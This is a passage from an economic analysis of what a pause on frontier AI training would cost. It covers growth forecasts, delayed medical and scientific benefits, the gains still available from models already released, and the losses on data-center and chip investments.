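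Acemoglu's 2024 estimate was far lower than any of these. He expected AI to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, because most of the tasks it could affect were of low value or too hard to automate reliably. He used the same basic formula as Korinek and colleagues, multiplying the share of tasks affected by the saving on each, so the gap between them comes mostly from the inputs. In an October 2026 discussion collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026), he wrote that current models clearly have "impressive capabilities", but he suspects that the labs are building "distorted intelligence rather than superintelligence". His 2024 estimate covered the near-term use of that year's AI, so it's a poor guide to the models that a limit would delay.

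### The price of a year under each view

The table applies the delay formula to each view, with 2 percent growth during the delay and everything AI adds arriving a year late.

| View | US growth per year | Output lost to a one-year delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu's 2024 estimate | about 2.1% | 0.07% |
| Anthropic's modest scenario | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Survey median | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Economists, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 1.5% |
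| Moll and Imas's baseline | 4–5% | 2–3% |
| Anthropic's substantial scenario | 5.4% | 3.3% |
| Anthropic's extreme scenario | 15.4% | 12.5% |
| Upper end of the explosive forecasts | 30% | 24% |

For a $30 trillion economy, the loss ranges from about $20 billion to more than $7 trillion a year. A small chance of explosive growth can account for most of the expected cost. With a 20 percent chance of 15 percent growth and an 80 percent chance of 2.5 percent growth, a one-year delay would lower expected output by about 2.8 percent, nearly six times the loss at the survey median.

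These losses recur every year unless AI's gains level off once it has taken over the work it can do. If they do, AI raises output but not its long-run growth rate, and the delay costs one year of the final gain in total. If output ended up 32 percent higher, the loss would be about a third of one year's GDP before discounting, whether the gain took five years to build up or thirty.

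## The value of medical and scientific progress that arrives later

Economists can estimate the monetary value of longer and healthier lives, which economic output figures mostly leave out. It is harder to estimate how much of this benefit a limit on AI training would delay, because new treatments also have to wait for laboratory work, clinical trials and regulatory approval.

### Clancy's trillion dollars

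The economist Matt Clancy, in *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* (2026), estimates what Americans would gain if technology progressed 5 percent faster than usual for a single year. Income per person would grow by 2.1 percent that year and then go back to its usual 2 percent. GDP per person is about $90,000, so the extra 0.1 percent comes to $90. New technology builds on old, so people keep the gain after growth returns to normal. The average American is about 40 and, if retirement comes at 65, has 25 working years left:

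$90 × 25 years × 340 million people = $765 billion

For health, Clancy starts from the long-run rise in US life expectancy, about 0.1 years every year. Progress that is 5 percent faster adds another 0.005 years, or 1.8 days per person. The US health department values a year of life at between $282,000 and $1.5 million, and Clancy uses the lowest figure:

0.005 years × $282,000 × 340 million people = $479 billion

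Together that makes about $1.2 trillion. With the department's highest figure, the health gain alone would be $2.55 trillion.

Clancy admits that the sum ignores discounting and people not yet born, and that it holds the $90 fixed when it would really grow with the economy. Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026) describes a fuller model, which projects the economy over 300 years and calculates how much cash, paid out today, would make people equally well off. Its default settings also give $1.2 trillion. The health half is less reliable than the income half because it assumes that technology drives most of the rise in life expectancy, which also has other causes, such as a decline in smoking.

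Séb Krier of Google DeepMind applied the argument to AI pauses, reasoning that if slightly faster progress is worth this much, slightly slower progress costs about as much, and that a pause would hold back a tool researchers use in many fields. Clancy's figures imply that each 1 percent of a year's progress is worth about $250 billion to Americans. Growth of 2.5 percent, the median forecast in the survey by Karger and colleagues, would mean progress a quarter faster than usual. Delaying that speed-up by a year would cost about $6 trillion if medicine sped up as much as everything else and existing models supplied none of the gain.

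In the essay, though, Clancy valued progress in general and left out risk. Faster progress would be worth the $1.2 trillion if it were as safe and as widely shared as past progress, but supporters of a pause doubt that frontier AI would meet those conditions. Clancy has separately modeled the benefits of faster science against the chance that better biology helps someone cause a pandemic. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, the owners of capital receive nearly all the extra output, so the gains would not be spread as $90 for everyone.

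### What longer life is worth

Clancy's single price for a year of life simplifies a method from Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel's *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2006). They begin with what a year of life is worth to a person of a given age. This is more than the person's income, because people also value their free time and get more enjoyment from what they buy than it costs them. Murphy and Topel then work out how much a medical advance raises the person's chance of being alive at each later age:

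value to one person = sum over future years of (rise in the chance of being alive × value of that year, discounted)

Suppose a treatment makes a 70-year-old 1 percentage point more likely to be alive in each of the next ten years. At $282,000 per year of life, the treatment is worth 10 × 0.01 × $282,000, or $28,200, to that person before discounting. The national value is the sum of these values for everyone alive now and in future generations.

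By this method, a permanent 1 percent cut in US cancer deaths would be worth nearly $500 billion, and a cure about $50 trillion. Medical advances also make each other more valuable, because someone saved from cancer by a new drug gains more years of life if they don't soon develop heart disease.

Slower aging would reduce many diseases at once, so it benefits from this effect more than a cure for any one of them. Andrew Scott, Martin Ellison and David Sinclair, in *The economic value of targeting aging* (2021), valued a slowdown that adds one year to US life expectancy at $38 trillion, and one that adds ten years at $367 trillion. Clancy's price would make a single year worth $96 trillion. Much of the difference is discounting, since most people would not live their extra year until decades from now. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom also starts from deaths due to aging in arguing about when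 to launch superintelligence.)

Those totals are the value of having the gain rather than never having it, and a delay costs far less. If the yearly benefit grows by 1 percent a year and the discount rate is 3 percent, getting the gain a year late loses about 2 percent of the total. The loss is roughly $0.75 trillion for a one-year gain in life expectancy and $7 trillion for a ten-year gain.

### One disease, one year late

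Cancer kills about 620,000 Americans a year. Suppose stronger AI would lead to treatments that prevent a tenth of those deaths, a share picked only for illustration. If the treatments reach patients *d* years late:

extra deaths = 620,000 × 0.10 × *d*

A one-year delay in the treatments adds 62,000 deaths. The number is the same if hospitals adopt the treatments gradually, because each stage of adoption comes a year late. At a value of a statistical life of $10 million, the loss is $620 billion, about 2 percent of US GDP. If the treatments were ten years away even without the delay, the present value of the loss at a 3 percent discount rate would be about $460 billion.

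A VSL assigns the same value to every death, but most people who die of cancer are old. If each of them would otherwise have lived another 12 years, the health department's lowest value for a year of life gives $3.4 million per death and $210 billion in total. Its highest value gives a total of $1.1 trillion. Worldwide, cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so the same treatments would prevent a million deaths a year if they reached everyone, which new cancer drugs rarely do.

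All these figures are proportional to *d*, the delay that patients experience. It can differ from the length of a training pause.

### Which stages AI shortened for rentosertib

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to help design the molecule. On September 9, 2026, the company announced the first dose in what it calls the world's first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. Regulators usually require this kind of large trial before approving a drug. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

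| Stage | Approximate time |
| --- | --- |
| Choosing the target and designing the molecule | 18 months, ending in early 2021 |
| Animal tests and preparation for human trials | 1 year |
| First human trials, through the Phase 2a results | Early 2022 to late 2024 |
| Preparation for Phase 3 | 20 months |
| Phase 3 and approval | 3 to 4 years from September 2026 |

AI shortened the stage in the first row. Insilico says this stage often takes two and a half to four years by conventional methods, so AI saved perhaps one to two and a half years out of more than a decade. Even if a future model completed the stage overnight, a similar drug would take only 18 months less than rentosertib to reach patients.

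The Phase 3 trial of rentosertib will follow about 320 patients for 52 weeks each, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*. A better AI model can't shorten that follow-up. Doctors need the larger trial because Phase 2a had only 71 patients in four groups. In that trial, patients taking 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out 98 milliliters more air after 12 weeks, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 milliliters less. The 20 months before Phase 3 look easier to shorten, since much of that time presumably went on planning, paperwork and talks with regulators.

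Slow trials limit how much time AI can save, but a pause can still delay new drugs. If Insilico had begun a year later, every later stage, including approval, would have moved back by a year. For a drug that nobody could begin without a stronger model, a one-year pause therefore means that patients get it a year later, though that delay comes many years from now.

### More ideas than laboratories can test

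The delay may be shorter if researchers already have more promising ideas than they can test. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But about 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown over the past two years, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk.

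Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026) that about 44 percent also said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Of the scientists who save time with AI, 46 percent spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its work. These figures are the scientists' own estimates, and recruitment through online panels may have brought in too many heavy AI users.

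Seven hours is about 15 percent of a 45-hour week. If discovery sped up in proportion, the gain would be worth almost $4 trillion to Americans for each year it continued, by Clancy's figures. The growing backlog suggests that discovery has sped up by less. The time saving also comes from models that scientists already have, which a pause would leave in place.

How much a backlog protects patients depends on whether stronger models would bring more ideas or better ones. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 drug candidates a year and has 300 waiting, of which one in ten will succeed. A year without new candidates doesn't reduce its output, because it still runs 100 tests and finds 10 drugs. But if a stronger model would have supplied candidates that succeed twice as often, the pause means the laboratory finds 10 fewer drugs that year, however long its backlog is.

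There is some evidence that AI can produce better drug candidates, at least in the early stages of development. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes asking Claude to design proteins that attach to 15 chosen targets, a common early step in making a drug. Claude succeeded on 14, and between 22 and 35 percent of its designs worked, compared with 10 to 15 percent in a typical project. However, these laboratory tests only measured binding, and roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials still fail, often because they are ineffective or unsafe in people.

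Society could also build more laboratories, with or without a pause. Robots can already run some chemistry experiments. The biomedical data scientist James Zou told Hall that work with animals is much harder to automate, and existing automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

### Decades of biology in a few years

The best-known forecast of the progress a pause would delay is in Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which says powerful AI could make biological discovery at least ten times as fast and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. Anthropic's *Introducing our Science Blog* (2026) describes early signs of this speedup, such as individual researchers running analyses that once needed a whole team. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports that 98 percent of survey respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field, although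 the respondents were researchers who had signed up for a special ChatGPT plan.

The table applies Clancy's health calculation to speed-ups larger than 5 percent. The last column uses Scott, Ellison and Sinclair's estimate of $38 trillion for each added year of life expectancy.

| Medical progress with stronger AI | Life expectancy lost to a one-year delay | Value to Americans, Clancy's price | Value at $38 trillion per year |
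| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% faster | 1.8 days | $0.5 trillion | $0.2 trillion |
| Twice as fast | 5 weeks | $9.6 trillion | $3.8 trillion |
| Ten times as fast | 11 months | $86 trillion | $34 trillion |

The bottom row assumes the fast progress never ends, so life expectancy stays 11 months behind forever. Amodei forecast a burst of 5 to 10 years. If progress then slowed, the delayed world would catch up a year later, and the loss would be close to the $7 trillion cost of getting ten extra years of life expectancy one year late. That is still a very large loss, and Amodei nevertheless wants to slow frontier AI development.

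Whether tenfold faster progress is plausible depends on how much of the work AI can't speed up. If experiments and trials that must run at today's pace take up a share *p* of a project's current time, the project can never run more than 1 ÷ *p* times as fast. If they take up half the time, the project can at most double its speed. Tenfold faster progress requires that they take up no more than a tenth.

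Anthropic found a similar pattern when it classified 207,000 research sessions for *How scientists use Claude* (2026). PyTorchKR's Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), reports that scientists hardly used Claude for the fifth of tasks that AI is least able to do, which includes most physical work. In the study's scenarios, current AI could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science, which have few physical steps, and automating every non-physical step could raise it 15- or 16-fold. Drug development has many physical steps, and they took most of the time in rentosertib's case.

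Amodei anticipated the objection that trials are slow, arguing that many take so long because researchers need large samples to detect the effect of drugs that barely work. Drugs with strong effects could be tested faster, and the first Covid vaccines took less than a year. But the Covid trials finished quickly partly because so many people were catching the virus, which gave researchers an answer within months. A trial of a drug to slow aging might have to run for years before enough participants died or fell ill, unless regulators accepted an early marker such as a blood test.

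Mathematical results can be checked much faster than medical ones. On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day the proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, writes that checking a candidate solution in mathematics costs almost nothing, while a biomedical test is slow and expensive and often gives only part of the answer. A training pause would therefore delay mathematical results by almost the length of the pause. The resulting loss in money or lives is much harder to estimate, because a theorem may not be used for decades, if ever.

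### Specialized models

A cap could exempt specialized scientific models. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, needed thousands of times less training compute than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 chatbot model, so a compute threshold aimed at frontier models would not cover it. Such a threshold would not have affected the design of rentosertib either, because Insilico chose the drug's target and designed the molecule with its own specialized software before ChatGPT existed.

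Specialized models account for a large part of AI's use in science. Codreanu and colleagues counted more than 2,600 of them, in fields from weather forecasting to materials, and the scientists they surveyed used them about as much as they used coding assistants. The study describes specialized and general models as complements, with scientists using general models mainly for coding, writing and broad analysis, and specialized ones for predictions within their field. If a cap exempted specialized models, they could keep improving while general models stayed at their present level, so science would lose only part of the speed-up.

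An exemption for medical models would be hardest to grant in biology, where it would do the most for health. A model that designs useful proteins may also help someone design a toxin. The US government's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked, set the training-compute threshold for reporting a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences than for general models. A limit with similar thresholds would apply to some medical models at much lower levels of compute than to chatbots.

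## What models already released could deliver during a pause

General models already on the market would stay in use during a pause, and most firms have barely started using them. In September 2026, Guthmann asked how much AI capability and GDP growth the world would lose if only frontier training stopped, assuming anyone could download a model as good as Anthropic's Fable or OpenAI's Astra. One guess in online debates about pauses is that growth would still exceed 5 percent a year with AI frozen at 2027 levels, mainly because firms would build it into robots. That guess came without a calculation, and a limit on chips would also slow the training of robots.

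Anthropic has published something closer to a calculation, though it was not writing about a pause.

### Anthropic's estimate of 1.8 points a year

Anthropic estimated that its late-2025 models would add 1.8 percentage points a year to growth in US labor productivity (output per hour worked) if the whole economy adopted them over ten years and they never improved. That would double the recent growth rate. After ten years, an hour of work would produce roughly 20 percent more than without AI.

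The researchers took 100,000 conversations with Claude and had Claude judge two things about each: how long a professional would have needed without AI, and how long the user took with it. The average task would have taken about 90 minutes, and AI cut the time by about 80 percent. The researchers then matched the conversations to O*NET, a US database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Any task that rarely or never appeared in the conversations got a gain of zero. Each remaining task adds to national productivity as follows:

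contribution = occupation's share of all wages × task's share of working time × ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI)

By Claude's estimate, programmers spend 23 percent of their time writing and maintaining code. Cutting that time by 80 percent makes the work five times as fast, and the natural log of 5 is 1.61. If programmers earned 2 percent of all US wages (a figure made up for the example), this one task would add 0.02 × 0.23 × 1.61 = 0.0074, or 0.74 percent, to national productivity. All the tasks together add about 18 percent, or 1.8 points a year over ten years. With time savings of 80 percent, that total means AI speeds up about a ninth of all paid work, weighted by wages. Software developers account for 19 percent of the gain.

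The 1.8 points also include the effect of extra investment, since firms usually buy more equipment when their workers become more productive. Without that investment, the gain is about 1.1 points.

### Failed tasks, bottlenecks and a convenient threshold

The original estimate assumed that Claude succeeded in every conversation. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) repeated the analysis with a million conversations and a million records from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. This time it multiplied the gain on each task by Claude's success rate on that task.

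They also tested for bottlenecks. By the formula above, the programmer in the example becomes 45 percent more productive, which is only possible if the job can shift toward writing code. A programmer who has to keep every part of the job in its old proportion gains 23 percent, because meetings and testing take as long as before. Anthropic's version of the correction for bottlenecks assumes that the tasks within a job are poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of 0.5).

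| Extra productivity growth, points per year | Claude.ai chats | Business use through the API |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original method | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Corrected for failed tasks | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Corrected for bottlenecks | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Corrected for both | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The second study reproduces the estimate of 1.8 points a year, but not independently. From a million conversations, the researchers counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times, and according to a footnote they chose that threshold because it matched the earlier result. If they had counted every task that appeared at least 15 times, the estimate would have been about 5 points a year. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on whether rare uses of AI are early signs of wide use or just oddities.

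The time savings are also doubtful. Anthropic tested Claude's estimates on 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times, and they did only slightly worse than the developers' own forecasts (a rank correlation of 0.44 against 0.50). But that test covers only how long tasks take without AI, and Claude's estimates can't include the time users spend checking or redoing its work after the chat ends. Controlled trials, some of them with older models, have mostly found savings of between 14 and 56 percent, and at least one found that AI slowed people down. If the true saving were 40 percent on every task, the original formula would give about 0.6 points a year instead of 1.8.

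The estimate also omits gains from faster research, new products and any reorganization of firms, which makes it too low. It is based on the models of late 2025, and a pause beginning now would leave much better ones available.

### How far businesses had got by late 2026

Ten years to full adoption is an assumption, which can be compared with survey data on actual adoption. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7 percent said yes in September 2023. In November 2025, the Bureau broadened the question to cover any business function. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that the share answering yes to the new wording rose from 17.3 percent that month to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. Adoption is higher among firms with at least 250 employees, at 40.7 percent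 by Willison's (2026) calculation in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

At that pace, nearly every firm would use AI in about nine years, close to what Anthropic assumed. But a company counts as a user even if only one employee asked a chatbot one question. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of their firms used AI, the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said it had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or just under half a percentage point a year. That is below Anthropic's lowest corrected figure, even though the executives had no reason to assume that models would stop improving.

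The most pessimistic assessment came in October 2026 from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who found that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*). Profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker were rising at the seven largest technology companies but flat across the rest of the S&P 500. Slok also found no AI effect in the San Francisco Fed's measure of productivity, which adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and machines.

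Flat margins are weak evidence, because competing firms often pass their savings on to customers. Flat revenue per worker is stronger evidence, but any gain so far should be small. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI was used for about a tenth of the work it could affect. Anthropic's estimate, corrected for failed tasks, implies that full adoption would raise productivity by 12 percent, so a tenth of that adoption would have raised it by 1.2 percent by now. That is 0.3 percentage points a year over the four years since ChatGPT appeared, and productivity growth often changes by more than that from year to year for unrelated reasons.

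Goldman Sachs's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, is more hopeful than Slok and expects AI investment to eventually raise productivity and profits. He also sees effects spreading beyond technology, since employment is growing more slowly in the service industries where more firms use AI, although this correlation doesn't show that AI is the cause.

### Why adoption takes years

Electricity is the standard comparison, and the economic historian Paul David developed it in detail. American power stations began selling electricity in the early 1880s. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories, and they did not supply half until around 1920. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s.

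A steam-powered factory drove all its machines from one engine through shafts and belts. Many owners first replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept everything else, which saved a little fuel. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then put up lighter, single-story buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Few wanted to scrap a working factory to do that, so most waited until the old one wore out. Electricity also became much cheaper in the meantime.

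A firm that gives its staff a chatbot is at about the same stage as the owner who replaced the engine. Anthropic's estimate of 1.8 points counts only the gains from that stage, when existing tasks are done faster. A law firm that drafts contracts five times faster but still has one partner reviewing every page will finish few extra contracts until it changes how it reviews them, which takes time but doesn't necessarily require a better model.

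AI might spread faster than electricity did. Anthropic compared Claude use per person across US states in August and November 2025. The simplest estimate from the data was that the gaps between states shrank by 23 percent in a quarter, a pace that would halve them in eight months. At 1 percent a quarter, about the pace of the major technologies of the 20th century, halving them would take 17 years. Anthropic estimates that reaching equal use would take two to five years. But the comparison covers a single three-month interval, and use could still be shallow even if it were equal across states.

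Others expect a long wait for the economic gains, however good the models get. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog summarizing Jones's research on weak links, suggests that AI's effect on total growth may look modest for a couple of decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* examines a similar forecast by the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think the large economic effects will take decades. If these forecasts are right, a short pause now would cost little, because most of the gains are far off and depend on changes inside firms.

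### Does adoption depend on newer models?

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, said in March 2026 that existing models could still transform much white-collar work over the next 5 to 10 years if AI development stopped "right now" (quoted in gentic.news' *The AI Plateau*, 2026). Slok partly supports this in his note, writing that mainstream companies do not need the latest model and will not pay for it. People also get better at using the models they have. Anthropic (2026) found in March that experienced users attempt more valuable tasks and get more successful answers. Some of them may have been more skilled from the start, but any gain from practice would continue under a pause. Companies could also move chips from training to inference and serve more users.

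A pause might even speed up adoption. A company that expects a much better model in six months has good reason to put off redesigning its work around the current one. If it knew that no better model was coming for two years, it could go ahead with the redesign.

Anthropic's correction to its estimate is the best evidence that better models would add to these gains. Allowing for failed tasks cut the estimate for chats from 1.8 points to 1.2, so a model that did the same work without failing would add 0.6 points a year. Reliability may matter even more than that, because a company can't leave a task to AI if someone has to check every result. Slok says ordinary firms are starting to treat AI spending as a cost that weighs on margins, which suggests that price is also holding some of them back.

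Both problems can be partly solved without training stronger models. In Anthropic's data, success rates fall much more slowly as tasks get longer in chats, where people can correct the model as it works, than in automated business use. By extrapolation, chat users would succeed half the time on tasks that would take a professional 19 hours. That result is inflated because users choose their own tasks, but better software for checking and correcting AI's work would probably recover some of the failures. Engineers can also lower prices by making a given model cheaper to run, and companies can train smaller models that match older, larger ones. A cap at today's level of capability would allow companies to train these smaller models, but a ban on all training would not.

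Businesses took up AI while developers kept releasing better models, so the adoption figures can't show how quickly adoption would proceed without better models. Adoption would probably continue during a pause but more slowly than it otherwise would, and the slowdown would probably be greatest in work where mistakes are expensive.

### Splitting a year's gains

A rough split requires two numbers: the share of suitable work that people do with AI, and how much productivity would rise if that share reached 100 percent. Their product is AI's contribution to productivity at any moment.

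Suppose adoption is 10 percent now and rises by 10 percentage points a year, roughly matching Anthropic's ten-year adoption period. Existing models would add 12 percent to productivity at full adoption, after correcting for failed tasks. Suppose also that each year of further training raises that figure by 2 percentage points. Eliminating a third of the failures would produce the first year's gain.

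- Today: 0.10 × 12 = 1.2 percent
- In a year, with new models: 0.20 × 14 = 2.8 percent
- In a year, with existing models only: 0.20 × 12 = 2.4 percent

AI adds 1.6 percent to output over the year without a pause and 1.2 percent with one. Three-quarters of the gain therefore requires no new training, and the pause leaves output 0.4 percent lower, or about $120 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy. If the pause also halves the speed of adoption, adoption reaches only 15 percent of work, AI adds 0.6 percent, and output is 1.0 percent lower, or $300 billion a year. The table applies the same assumptions to longer pauses.

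| Length of pause | AI's added output without the pause | Output lost if adoption stays on schedule | Output lost if adoption runs at half speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 1.6% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| 2 years | 3.6% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 5 years | 12.0% | 6.0% | 9.0% |

If adoption stays on schedule, a five-year pause leaves output 15 times further behind than a one-year pause does. By the fifth year, people do more of their work with AI, and the models they would have had without a pause are much better than the ones they have. Unused capability in existing models keeps losses small for the first year or two, but it makes up for less and less after that.

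The assumption of 2 points a year matters most, and it is a guess. If stronger models instead added 20 points in a single year, by taking over whole jobs or speeding up research, existing models would supply less than a quarter of that year's gain. Slow adoption of today's AI therefore offers little reassurance to people who expect explosive growth.

How long the loss lasts depends on what firms do during the pause. A company that has already reorganized its work around AI can usually switch to a better model quickly, so it could recover most of the lost output soon after the pause ends. A company that has put off reorganizing would still need years to do it.

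## Data centers, chips and power plants under a training halt

During a pause, companies could use their training chips to serve more customers. How much value the chips' owners lose depends mostly on whether there is enough demand for that extra service.

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that an AI campus costs about $41 billion for each gigawatt of power it draws. A gigawatt supplied year-round would power roughly 850,000 average US homes. The costs below are scaled up from Van Nieuwerburgh's figures for a 200-megawatt campus.

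| Part of a one-gigawatt campus | Cost | Typical life | Other possible uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips and other computing equipment | $28 billion | 5–6 years in company accounts | Inference |
| Buildings and cooling | $11 billion | Decades | Other data center tenants |
| Substations and grid connections | $2 billion | Decades | Any large user of electricity |

Van Nieuwerburgh expects US developers to complete 183 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2032 and another 118 later. This would take about $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the first 183 gigawatts would cost $7.5 trillion, and the remaining $2.8 trillion would presumably go into projects that open after 2032.

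Some of these campuses may never be built even without a training halt, in which case a halt could not strand them. Van Nieuwerburgh warned in an earlier draft that shortages of chips and power could hold back construction. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) reports that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November.

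### What would keep its value

Chips lose value faster than data centers or power plants. Companies spread the cost of a chip over its expected life. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the big cloud companies now assume five or six years for servers, up from three or four. The investor Michael Burry calls this a fraud, because Nvidia releases better chips every 12 to 18 months. Cooper finds the longer lives reasonable, though Amazon cut its estimate for some equipment from six years to five and took a charge of about $920 million on equipment it retired early.

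AI chips rarely break. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli 2026) notes that Google's cloud kept one GPU model in service for nine years after its launch, and that two groups of newer chips needed replacing at a rate of less than 1 percent a year. But a chip earns most of its money early, before better chips compete with it.

Old chips have had plenty of customers so far. Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, cites a price-tracking company that has seen rental prices rise for some older chips. Nvidia said in August that its chips were "fully utilized across every cloud we serve". But AI companies are currently also buying compute for training. A halt would remove that demand, so today's rental prices are a poor guide to prices under a halt.

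Buildings last much longer than chips, but those on AI campuses may be hard to reuse. Their racks can each draw more than 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 10 in older data centers, and an ordinary tenant would have little use for the cooling this requires. Many training campuses are also far from cities, whereas inference often needs to be near its users. Distance matters less for newer uses of AI, such as coding jobs that run for an hour, where an extra twentieth of a second is negligible.

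Power equipment has the widest choice of buyers, since a factory can use a substation and a power plant can sell to homes. A large grid connection can take years to get, so a site that already has one is valuable. The law firm BCLP's *Keep the “Infra” in AI Infra* (2026) argues that scarce power can preserve a site's value even when the hardware needs replacing. However, much of that scarcity comes from the AI boom. If a halt left a region with too many power plants, their owners would lose money and other customers would get cheaper electricity, so part of the loss would be a transfer to those customers.

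### How many chips a halt would free

Companies rarely publish how they divide their compute. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1 billion on research and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. Training and research made up about 69 percent of this total. Gartner projects a more even split in the market for rented AI compute in 2026, with $19 billion for training (45 percent) and $23.3 billion for inference, according to CIO Dive.

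The number of chips a halt would free depends heavily on its wording. Epoch AI estimates that about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into the final training runs of models it released. Most of the rest went into experiments and generating training data. A ban on final runs alone would free few chips directly, although companies would have less reason to keep experimenting.

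Epoch AI finds that frontier developers together do not use most of the world's working AI compute, and puts OpenAI's share at 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025. If frontier developers used 40 percent and devoted 70 percent of that to training and research, a halt would free 28 percent of the world's AI compute.

Other uses would then need to grow by 39 percent to fill the gap, which would take about six months if they doubled every year. A company with OpenAI's 2024 split would need to more than triple its inference, which would take 20 months at the same pace. Filling all the capacity would take longer, because chips already on order would keep arriving in the meantime.

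Demand might not keep doubling. MacCarthy and Klaus point out that businesses are moving to cheaper models and limiting their employees' use of expensive ones. Some of the past growth also came from the release of new models, which a halt would prevent.

### A write-down on one campus

Consider a new one-gigawatt campus that cost $41 billion and was worth that much just before the halt. Half of its chips do training and research, and the other half serve customers. The halt lasts for the rest of the chips' lives. Some of the freed chips find inference work, but the extra supply lowers the price of compute for every chip on the campus:

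value of the chips = $28 billion × share still working × (1 − fall in price)

In the middle case below, inference uses 60 percent of the freed chips, so 80 percent of all the chips stay in use. The price of compute falls by 25 percent, and the chips are worth $28 billion × 0.80 × 0.75 = $16.8 billion. The demand figures, price falls and building losses are assumptions chosen to show a wide range.

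| | Low inference demand | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freed chips that find inference work | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Fall in the price of compute | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| Loss from idle chips | $11.2 billion | $5.6 billion | $0 |
| Loss from lower prices | $8.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Loss on buildings and power equipment | $3.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $0 |
| Total write-down | $23.1 billion | $12.3 billion | $1.4 billion |
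| Share of the campus's cost | 56% | 30% | 3% |

The owner loses more than society does because lower compute prices benefit customers. In the middle case, customers who were already renting half the chips save $3.5 billion, though nobody benefits from chips that sit idle.

A one-year pause would cost much less. If the chips' income is spread evenly over five years, a one-year pause under the same conditions would cost their owner $3.9 billion with low demand, $2.2 billion in the middle case and $0.3 billion with high demand. If a new chip earns 30 percent of its lifetime income in its first year, the middle figure rises to $3.4 billion. The owner would recover some of this loss if the pause also delayed the arrival of better chips.

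Company accounts might show none of this. Rajgopal (2026) explains in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that under US rules, a company writes down equipment only if the undiscounted future cash it expects from the equipment falls below its book value. If a company had expected $40 billion from chips with a book value of $28 billion, losing 8 percent of that income in a one-year pause would leave $36.8 billion and require no write-down. Losing 40 percent in a permanent halt would leave $24 billion, and the company would have to mark the chips down to what a buyer would pay. That price is hard to establish because few people trade used AI chips.

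### Money spent and money saved

Once a campus is finished, its $41 billion cost has already been spent, so a halt affects only what the campus earns from then on. If the campus has not been built, the owner can cancel it and keep the money. Canceling a $41 billion campus loses $4 billion if it would have been worth $45 billion, and saves $6 billion if it would have been worth only $35 billion.

The owner of a half-built campus should finish it only if the finished site would be worth more than the remaining cost. Suppose a company has spent $15 billion and needs another $26 billion. In the middle case the finished campus would be worth $28.7 billion, so the company should finish it. With low demand it would be worth $17.9 billion, so the company should stop. It would then lose at most $15 billion, and less if it could sell some of the assets, instead of the $23.1 billion shown in the table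 for finishing the campus.

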